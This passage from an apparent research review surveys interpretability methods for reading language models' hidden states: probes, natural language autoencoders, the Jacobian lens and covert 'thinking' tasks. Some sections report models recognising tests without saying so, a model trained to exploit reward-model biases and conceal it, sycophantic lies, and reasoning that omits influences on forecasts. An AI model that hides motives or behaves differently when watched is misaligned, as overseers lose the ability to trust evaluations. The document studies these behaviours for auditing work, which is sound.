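Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found wider transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on true and false statements about any one of five subjects (definitions, facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics) worked well on the other four. But the same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to be dishonest, though this result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted true statements as lies in that test.

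When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types together, it worked well on all of them. The narrower probes had missed a pattern that was present, so a probe's failure on a new task does not show that the hidden states lack the information. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

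A probe may also fail on new tasks because it has learned a shortcut. For example, if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can use length to detect them, and it will fail on a dataset where wrong answers aren't longer. In one experiment by Villuri and colleagues, models wrote their own conclusions and often left them unfinished. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, including its length, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe.

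Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed their training data to prevent this. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the word correctly described the answer. All four combinations of a correct or wrong answer with "True" or "False" were equally common, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicted the label.

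They trained these probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The probes' AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, which contained questions about obscure subjects. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, but the two kinds also used different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. A probe with an AUC near 0.6 would make many errors on individual answers.

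Bhandari and colleagues used small neural networks as probes, and these usually did better than linear probes, so a linear probe can miss information that is present. A more flexible probe misses less, but it can also do more of the computation itself, which makes its success weaker evidence about the model.

### Confidence in forecasts

Probes can also estimate how likely a model's prediction is to come true. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts news events and states its confidence in each prediction. The model was overconfident. Answers it rated 93% likely to be right were right only 70% of the time.

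The researchers trained a probe to predict whether each forecast was right. They measured calibration by grouping forecasts with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its forecasts that were right. The average difference was 9.3 percentage points for the model's stated confidence and 4.4 points for the probe. But stated confidence and the probe were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUCs of 0.758 and 0.756).

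The probe therefore revealed no extra ability in this model to tell good forecasts from bad ones. A simple rule that lowered a stated 93% to 70%, and adjusted other values similarly, could correct much of the overconfidence without access to the hidden states. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues corrected one model's stated confidence this way, and the result was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

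The evidence for hidden information is stronger in another model, GLM-4.5-Air. The probe had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. It kept its advantage when the researchers removed cases in which the model had already mentioned a probability in its reasoning. The probe had a similar advantage in the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, but that advantage was no longer statistically reliable after they removed cases where the reasoning revealed the answer.

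Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecasting model's written reasoning reflected the evidence it had used. They removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of those 107 cases, and in 84% of cases over all the tests, including some in which the researchers added a misleading article. The written reasoning had left out an influence on the forecast, but anyone could have detected it by comparing the model's answers with and without the article.

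The reasoning often made little difference for a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions when the researchers made it answer immediately, and reasoning first raised its accuracy by only about 2 points.

### Reasoning before recalling a fact

Reasoning seems to help more with recalling facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that with reasoning, models could answer simple factual questions that they almost never got right without it. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation, regardless of the reasoning's content. The rest came from mentioning related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. When a model made up those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

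*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts that models appeared to have stored but could not recall directly with facts they did not appear to have stored. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the first group by reasoning, and 5% to 15% of the second. The second figure is a rough guide to how often a model can reach an answer by guessing or working it out. Reasoning also helped most with facts that are likely to be hard to recall. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.

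These results support the idea of hidden factual knowledge without relying on a probe, because the models produced the answers themselves. They also suggest a narrower reading of the 9% figure. That study prompted the models for the answer alone, so the 1,000 failed attempts show that the models could not produce those answers immediately, but they might have produced some of them if they had reasoned first.

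## Translating internal states into words

A probe measures one property, which the researcher must choose in advance. For example, a researcher who has not considered that a model might represent its task as a test will not train a probe to check. Newer methods turn a hidden state into words, so researchers can read it without deciding beforehand what to look for.

### Natural language autoencoders

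An autoencoder compresses data and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed one that compresses data into a short English text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. If h is the original state, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt state, training minimises

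L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ],

where ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers, and E is the average over many states and descriptions. The reconstructor learns from the correct answer, since the original state is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained,

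1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out a substantial part of each state.

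The formula does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning both models on summaries of ordinary text, which alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They checked the finished descriptions for a code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

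The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka late at night and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", and changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and later found such examples. These examples strongly support the descriptions because the researchers could check the training data without relying on the verbalizer.

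### Invented details and leading questions

Descriptions also contain false statements, or confabulations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the description of a rhyme about a carrot quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors by having another model pick out claims about the input text and check them. Claims about a passage's general theme, such as that it concerned the records of a Korean dynasty, were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once.

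The training objective may partly explain this pattern, because a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty can still help the reconstructor produce roughly the right state. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened reconstruction most, and removing related false claims worsened it more than removing unrelated false ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

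Repeating a claim across neighbouring tokens doesn't independently confirm it either, because those tokens may have similar hidden states and the same mistake can recur, much as neighbouring trials resembled one another in the disputed EEG study. More fundamentally, researchers can check claims about the text but not claims about what the model suspects or intends, so the error rate for the second kind is unknown.

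Other researchers train models called activation oracles to answer questions about a hidden state, such as what language the text is in. The oracles learn from examples in which the surrounding text supplies the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One version asked why the assistant had given an answer, and another asked whether it had done so "out of ethical concern". The second wording suggests a reply, so an oracle could agree without using the hidden state. A verbalizer receives no such hint, so a description that mentions Russian or a test is more informative.

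### Unspoken test awareness

Before releasing a model, companies observe how it behaves in invented situations. The results may be misleading if the model recognises the situation as a test and behaves differently because of it. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also represent a situation as a test without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and generated a description for each token. Another model judged whether each description indicated a test, and a transcript counted as positive if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

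They applied this to 16 evaluations, of which seven tested the model's conduct and nine its abilities. In 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts were positive, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports that 26% of transcripts were positive on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

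For comparison, the researchers applied the method to transcripts from real use. It flagged 2 of 50 internal sessions (4%) with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and under 1% of conversations on claude.ai. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected that topic rather than a belief that the session was a test. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation that barely exceeds 5% may be no different from ordinary coding. The 26% figure is harder to attribute to noise, although a verbalizer might recognise a well-known benchmark from its own training.

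### Validating a belief that no one can observe

No one has a record of what the model believed during these tasks, so the researchers could not calculate the method's sensitivity or specificity. Instead, they varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the measure changed in the same direction. The comparison between evaluations and real use was one of three such tests.

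Another approach was to make test questions look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Across 11 evaluations, the rewritten prompts produced the same number of positive transcripts or fewer, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

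The researchers also changed the hidden states directly. They took the difference between the states produced by a prompt saying that the model was being tested and those produced by a matched prompt. Adding this difference raised the share of positive transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. This happened even on evaluations where the model never wrote about a test.

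Each manipulation leaves room for another explanation. Rewriting a question removes its test-like format, so the verbalizer might mention tests less often even if the model's belief stayed the same. Adding a test-related signal to the hidden states may show only that the verbalizer can detect an inserted signal. Subtracting the signal is more informative, because it reduced signs that had appeared without any intervention. Together, the three results make it unlikely that the descriptions are unrelated to how the model represents its situation.

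Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the model could then look back over the whole transcript and notice clues it had not used before, and its answer may not be honest. The verbalizer sees one hidden state at a time, so it has less opportunity to work out the answer itself.

The results can show that one rate is higher than another, but a rate of 26% does not mean that the model was 26% confident it was in a test, or that it believed this on 26% of the problems. The rate depends on how many tokens the researchers examine. If every token had the same independent chance of a positive description, a rate of 26% with 50 tokens would become 6% with 10 tokens and 45% with 100. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

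Their blackmail test shows that the method can also miss a lot. In it, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to use the affair for blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but one of the method's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, the method found signs of test awareness less often than they appeared in the model's own writing.

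Sampling explains part of this. If only 20 of a response's 3,000 tokens carried the sign, a random selection of 50 would include at least one 28% of the time. But even tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention a test, so examining more tokens would not solve the whole problem. Like the patients who followed commands at the bedside but failed the brain tests, these transcripts are known cases that the method missed. A low score on another evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model did not think it was being tested.

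### Searching for a planted motive

Verbalizers can also help investigators who do not know what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which earlier researchers had planted a motive. Those researchers had used invented documents to teach the model that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

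An automated auditor, itself a Claude model, questioned the altered model and read a verbalizer's descriptions of that model's hidden states. The auditor succeeded only if it discovered that the altered model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for examining hidden states.

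The verbalizer mainly helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but revealed few additional behaviours. Its descriptions also depended on the layer. At a later layer, they often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, it may have supplied some of the information from its own weights.

The auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that a model has such a motive, and the audit never raises a false alarm, an audit that finds nothing would lower that chance only to about 46%.

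### The Jacobian lens

A natural language autoencoder takes a lot of compute, since it requires training two language models and then generating hundreds of tokens for each hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes less compute. The J-lens lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

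A small change to a hidden state affects the layers above it, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the amount by which each number in the final layer changes for a small change in each number of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the effects in 1,000 texts and averaged them:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's state at the same token or a later one. The average gives one table for each layer. To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by the table for its layer and apply the model's usual last step:

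lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h) ).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Averaging across texts removes effects specific to one text. Suppose a change in the hidden state raises the score of "danger" by 3, 2 and 1 in three texts, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 3, 0 and −3. The average effect is 2 for "danger" and 0 for "Tuesday", so only "danger" ranks highly.

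In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and writes "all my pain is gone". The researchers read the hidden state at "is", before the model began its reply. With a dose of 8,000 mg, the top words included "unsafe" and "dangerous", but with 1,000 mg they included "safe" and "safely". Only the dose differed between the messages, so the hidden state reflected an assessment that the user had not written. Showing that the model uses such an assessment would require an intervention.

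The J-lens refines the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's last step directly to an earlier hidden state. Their results agree in the last several layers, but the J-lens output becomes readable at earlier layers. In the first third of the layers, it is mostly noise. The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it does not show how those concepts relate. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model is counting a spider's legs or has only brought together associated words.

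Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the same altered model that the auditors investigated. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the model was asked for 17 times 23, and they never appeared in a version without the planted motive. The comparison is well controlled, but the researchers already knew which two words to count, while an auditor would have to notice them among many others.

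They also built a simple measure of test awareness by comparing the scores of the words "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. The three manipulations affected this measure much as they had affected the verbalizer. The rewritten prompts lowered the average score on all 11 evaluations, and the drop was reliable on eight. In a separate set of transcripts, the J-lens score distinguished positions that the verbalizer had flagged from other positions with an AUC of 0.853.

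This agreement is less useful for finding individual cases, because the verbalizer flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the J-lens scores for flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that selects 5% of the unflagged positions would select about 44% of the flagged ones. Only about 2% of the selected positions would then be positions the verbalizer had flagged.

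The methods gave conflicting results for the user who mentioned vodka. An auditor reading the J-lens at one layer found no words related to Russian before "vodka" and concluded that the model had not yet represented the user as Russian. But the model replied in Russian even without that word, so the J-lens probably missed something. The missing information may have been at another layer, or in a form that no single token expresses.

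### Assessments and replications

Anthropic invited several outside experts to assess the J-lens. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects their replies, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the internal workings of language models.

The evidence persuaded Nanda that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. Nanda expects the method to be good at suggesting explanations for strange behaviour but less good at confirming them, with many false positives. The results on planted motives impressed Nanda, but planting a motive through training can make a model return to a narrow subject in every context, so a motive that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find.

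Nanda calls the evidence on test awareness "fairly impressive but not conclusive" and is not fully convinced that verbalizers measure test awareness well. Verbalizers and the J-lens may agree partly because both depend on how the model represents words. If the J-lens showed signs of test awareness during an evaluation, Nanda would be moderately more confident that the model had recognised the test.

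Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 short texts to calculate the averages. They reproduced the results on multilingual text and typing errors, and had moderate success when they told the model to think about something. Their tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests that mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain these failures.

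Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these often appeared in the J-lens readout when a sentence was ambiguous. A model without such tokens might represent the same idea, but the J-lens would have no single token for it.

The J-lens did worse on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters, the logit lens was better at identifying the model's next token at 33 of the 34 layers tested. That comparison alone is unfair to the J-lens, which is meant to find words the model may use later and seldom identifies the next token before the last few layers, even in Claude. But in GPT-2 the J-lens was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, a test closer to its purpose. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large models and do not know whether small ones organise information in the same way.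 Researchers would therefore need to check that the J-lens works on a small model before treating an empty readout as evidence that the model lacks a concept.

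## Telling a model to hold a thought in mind

When a description of a hidden state suggests that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers have no independent record of what the model represented to check this against. They can avoid this problem by choosing the content themselves. They tell the model to think about one thing while it writes about something else, then look for the chosen thought in its hidden states. Neurologists did much the same when they asked patients lying still in a scanner to imagine playing tennis.

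With patients, the experiment mainly tests whether they understood the instruction. A model can usually show this in words, so the experiment is useful instead for testing whether a model can hold content that does not appear in its writing, and whether researchers can find that content.

### Copying a sentence while thinking about something else

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and to write nothing else. In a matching prompt, Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums. The model should write the same sentence either way, so any effect of the instruction should appear only in the hidden states.

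To find the word there, Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average state for similar requests about other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept. Lindsey then compared v with the hidden state h at each token of the copied sentence, using the cosine similarity

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

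Every Claude model represented the word more strongly when the prompt said to think about it than when the prompt said not to. Even when told not to think about it, most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words. The difference between the two prompts usually emerged in the later half of the layers. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's signal then fell back to baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, the signal stayed above baseline to the end, which suggests that they were still partly preparing to write the word.

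Lindsey also checked whether positive or negative wording alone produced the difference. Promising a reward ("If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded") instead of threatening punishment had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Changing "If you think" to "If I think" greatly weakened or removed this effect, so the models were also sensitive to who was supposed to do the thinking.

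A replication on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, found the same effect with 50 words and 50 sentences. It also included prompts that never mentioned the word. Gemma's hidden states were almost the same with these prompts as when it was told not to think about the word.

The apparent size of the effect depended on the method, so a researcher who used only cosine similarity could have mistaken a clear effect for a marginal one. By cosine similarity, the effect was small compared with the ordinary variation among unrelated words. A natural language autoencoder separated the conditions much more clearly. Another model rated how plainly each of the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the word, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.4 with a prompt to think about the word, 1.2 with a prompt not to think about it, and 0.04 with a prompt that did not mention it.

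In 712 of 2,500 trials with the "think" instruction, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it added the word it had been told to think about. In the remaining trials, the signal was strongest after words such as "the" and "of", where a noun could come next. Part of the signal may therefore reflect an inclination to write the word, a possibility that Lindsey also raises.

With the "don't think" instruction, only four of 2,500 copies were inaccurate, and in all four the sentence to be copied contained the forbidden word. When Gemma was told to copy "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" without thinking about bread, it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

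Another replication, on 14 open models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters, prevented such slips by supplying the copied sentence instead of letting the model write it. The effect appeared in every model, with no clear trend by size. Because even the small models showed it, the researchers suspect that the instruction simply marks some tokens as deserving more attention, which would not require a model to monitor its own thoughts.

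### Silent arithmetic

The word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so finding it in the hidden states is weak evidence that the model is doing anything with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a harder test, in which the target does not appear in the prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. They read the hidden states partway through "crookedly" with the J-lens, which lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to write. The top words included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven" in later layers. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits instead, the top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In both cases, the J-lens showed only the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers. The words "nine",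 "seven" and "orange" were not in the prompt, so the hidden states held more than a copy of its words.

But the model may not have needed an instruction to do the calculation. When the researchers only mentioned the expression or the category, the target still reached the top of the J-lens list in most trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. Claude may work out 3² − 2 whenever it reads the expression, just as the word "tennis" might set off activity in a patient who is not trying to imagine anything. The measure could also understate the instruction's effect, because a trial counted as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and any token, however briefly.

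When the model was told "Do not think about X", X appeared in the readout about as often as when X was merely mentioned. It appeared much less often when the model was told that X was irrelevant to the task. People also find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to.

In another experiment with 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five words in nearly every trial. "Damn" also reached the top five in 82% of trials after the model was trained as an assistant, compared with 30% before that training. It never appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure. However, the model almost never suppressed the concept, which left few successes for comparison, and "damn" may be a response to the prohibition itself.

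The researchers found better evidence that the model does some work while it copies by giving it two things to think about at once. Two sets of concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and a sum usually appeared at different tokens. When one was among the top ten words at a token, the other was there 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers matched readouts from separate prompts. The answer to the sum also reached the top five in 72% of responses, down from 95% when the model had nothing else to think about. A stored record of two instructions would not obviously produce this interference, although two automatic computations might.

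### A comparison of 25 models

A 2026 comparison of 25 models used the same copying task, with 50 neutral sentences and 10 concepts, to measure several kinds of control. Hidden states vary more in some models than in others, so the researchers expressed most of the results as a d′, which measures each change against the model's own ordinary variation. These were the main results:

| Instruction | Effect on the hidden states |
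|---|---|
| Think about the concept | A rise in nearly every model, often a large one |
| Do not think about it | Almost no fall below the level without an instruction |
| Think about it at a strength of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 | Signal in the right order in most models |
| Think about it only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence | A rise in the right place, most reliably at the end |
| Think about it only at a named layer | No effect in any model |

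The researchers combined six measures into a score from 0 (chance) to 1 (full control). Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the comparison, scored highest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which ran at a low reasoning setting, had the two lowest scores. Model size did not predict the score. The researchers based their standard for full control partly on the best results in the group, so the scores do not measure absolute ability.

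The near-zero scores for suppression need careful interpretation because there was little to suppress. A model copying a sentence about a crowded bus has little reason to represent bread. Most models brought the signal down to the level it would have had without a mention of bread, which is arguably what they were told to do. A better test would use sentences that normally lead a model to represent the concept, such as one about a bakery.

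The failure to target a layer is understandable, because a model can tell from the text how much of the sentence it has copied, but not which layer is active. Similarly, Owen's patient could imagine playing tennis, but we would not expect her to activate a brain area just because a doctor named it.

The ability seems to develop without special training. In two versions of OLMo, an open model, the combined score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.38 at the end of the main stage, then changed little. When the models had to solve algebra problems instead of copying, the concept's signal remained high as the problems became harder, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest decline in control. Thinking about the concept did not measurably reduce the models' accuracy.

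### Following an instruction or remembering it

A reader of the 25-model comparison objected that it might not measure control over thoughts. To follow an instruction, a model has to keep some record of it. After "think about bread at strength 4", the hidden states might contain something like a note that the extra topic is bread and the requested strength is 4. That record could produce a stronger signal for bread even if the model were not otherwise thinking about bread. After "don't think about bread", the model might store "avoid bread" in a form that the researchers' measure of bread does not detect.

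The researchers accepted this possibility but thought that such a record broadly fit what they wanted to measure. The models' hidden states under instructions to think about something differed from those under instructions not to, and from those under unrelated instructions. The researchers suggested that more detailed tasks might separate the two explanations.

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues partly supports the objection. They showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The J-lens signal for "python" rose. The researchers also used a probe for the features of real Python code, with the part that overlapped with the J-lens removed, and its reading hardly moved. Across this and three similar tasks, instructions to imagine something moved such probes by at most about one standard deviation, while real examples moved them by three to six. The instruction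 added a label without changing how the model represented the code. But a person who imagines one thing while looking at another also still sees what is there, so this result does not show that the label is only a record of the task.

Another approach avoids naming the concept. In neurofeedback, people see a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for language models. They put examples in the prompt, labelled according to the model's activity along a particular direction in its hidden states, and tested whether the model could report or shift its activity along that direction. It could do so for some directions, especially those with a clear meaning, but the results suggest that models can monitor only a small part of their activity. This design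 removes the cue word, but Lindsey points out that a model might still notice what kind of text goes with each label and prepare to write more of it.

Clinical researchers had the same worry about the tennis instruction, but two of their controls work less well on language models. Sustained activity is weaker evidence in a model because the model can attend to the whole prompt at every token. Distinct patterns for two instructions are also weaker evidence, because the words "bread" and "aquariums" would produce distinct patterns even if the model only stored them.

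The best control for a model would be a neutral cue, like the word "answer" in the yes-or-no questions that one patient answered through imagery. A prompt could say, "If the answer is yes, think about bread; if it is no, think about aquariums." It would then ask whether Canberra, or in another version Sydney, is the capital of Australia, and tell the model to write only an unrelated sentence. Both concepts appear in every prompt, so simply storing the words would not favour the right one. If B and A are the signals for bread and aquariums during copying, the score would be

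(B − A when the answer is yes) − (B − A when the answer is no).

Swapping which concept means "yes" in half of the trials would remove any link between a particular concept and the word "yes". A reliably positive score would show that the model had recalled the fact, applied the rule and carried the result in its hidden states without writing it.

This would show whether the signal merely reflects the words of the instruction, but not whether the model was thinking about bread or only representing bread as its assigned topic. That distinction matters for claims about mental control, but much less for a test of understanding, because the model would have to understand the question to choose the right topic either way.

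### Tests designed for patients

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available through a "global workspace". In their commentary on the J-lens, they suggested giving models several tests that researchers use with human participants and patients. Whatever these tests show about consciousness, they can help researchers distinguish deliberate from automatic uses of information.

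**The local-global test** uses short series of sounds. Suppose a patient hears four identical tones and then a different one, AAAAB, in 80% of the series, and five identical tones, AAAAA, in the other 20%. A brain that tracks only which tone tends to follow which will find the final B surprising, because A usually follows A. A brain that has learned the whole pattern will expect B and find a fifth A surprising. The two ways of predicting give opposite surprisals:

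| Final tone | Predicting from the previous tone | Predicting from the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| B | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |

According to Dehaene and Naccache, responses to the local change persist even in sleep and coma, while responses to the overall pattern depend on consciousness. They report no result for a model. Accurate prediction would not be enough, because a language model can continue a repeated pattern by copying from earlier text. It would be more informative if deleting what the J-lens reads impaired predictions based on the whole pattern but not those based on the previous tone.

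**Trace conditioning** tests whether someone can connect two events across a gap in time. In a common version, a person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, and eventually blinks at the tone. People can learn this link without being aware of it if the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, but learning appears to require awareness if the tone ends a second or two before the puff.

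An Anthropic researcher proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a list determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, deleting the contents of the J-lens readout impaired the model's completions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Longer gaps may be harder, in which case many kinds of damage would affect them first. Deleting an equal amount of other activity would test this. The comparison with people is also loose, because a model can access the first word directly without keeping it active across the gap.

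**The inclusion-exclusion task**, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991, sets deliberate control against automatic influence. Suppose a person glimpses the word "table" and then sees the letters "tab". They should complete the letters with the word they saw in the inclusion condition, and with any other word in the exclusion condition. If "table" comes to mind automatically but they do not recognise it as the word they saw, they will tend to write it even in the exclusion condition.

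Let C be the probability that the person can use the word deliberately, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically when they cannot. The rates of writing "table" are then

inclusion = C + A(1 − C)  and  exclusion = A(1 − C),

so C is the difference between them. A person who writes "table" 70% of the time in the first condition and 30% in the second has a C of 0.4 and an A of 0.5. The calculation assumes that the two influences are independent.

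Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this task on Claude. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model then had to name either that country or a different one. They used 63 items on which the model did both reliably, and deleted the J-lens direction for the implied concept at different depths in the model.

Deleting the concept in later layers, between 75% and 92% of the way through the model, made the model less likely to write "France" under either instruction, which fits the idea that those layers prepare the next word. Deleting it between 38% and 54% of the way through left naming largely intact but made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Deleting another concept of the same kind, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model does not explain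 the result.

The fivefold rise in failures began from a low rate because the researchers had selected items on which the model seldom failed. If failures rose from 2% to 10%, for instance, the model would still avoid the concept nine times out of ten. If naming stayed at 95%, C would fall only from 0.93 to 0.85.

Dehaene and Naccache compare the earlier layers to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back a habitual response. A simpler reading is that the deletion weakened the model's record of which country to avoid, while the clues in the sentence still made "France" likely. On either reading, the model could still name the country after the researchers deleted the country's direction from those layers, so the model could have worked out a concept even if it is missing from the J-lens readout there.

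## Whose knowledge the test is measuring

A test of hidden understanding usually needs a go-between, such as an examiner who asks the questions, a helper who steadies a patient's hand, or a classifier that reads a model's hidden states. If the go-between has the answer, the subject can appear to know it. Researchers can check for this by giving the subject and the go-between different information.

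### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. A panel of 13 experts looked for trickery and found none, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's success. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, alternating them so that tiredness or a bad mood would affect both. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both numbers.

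| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
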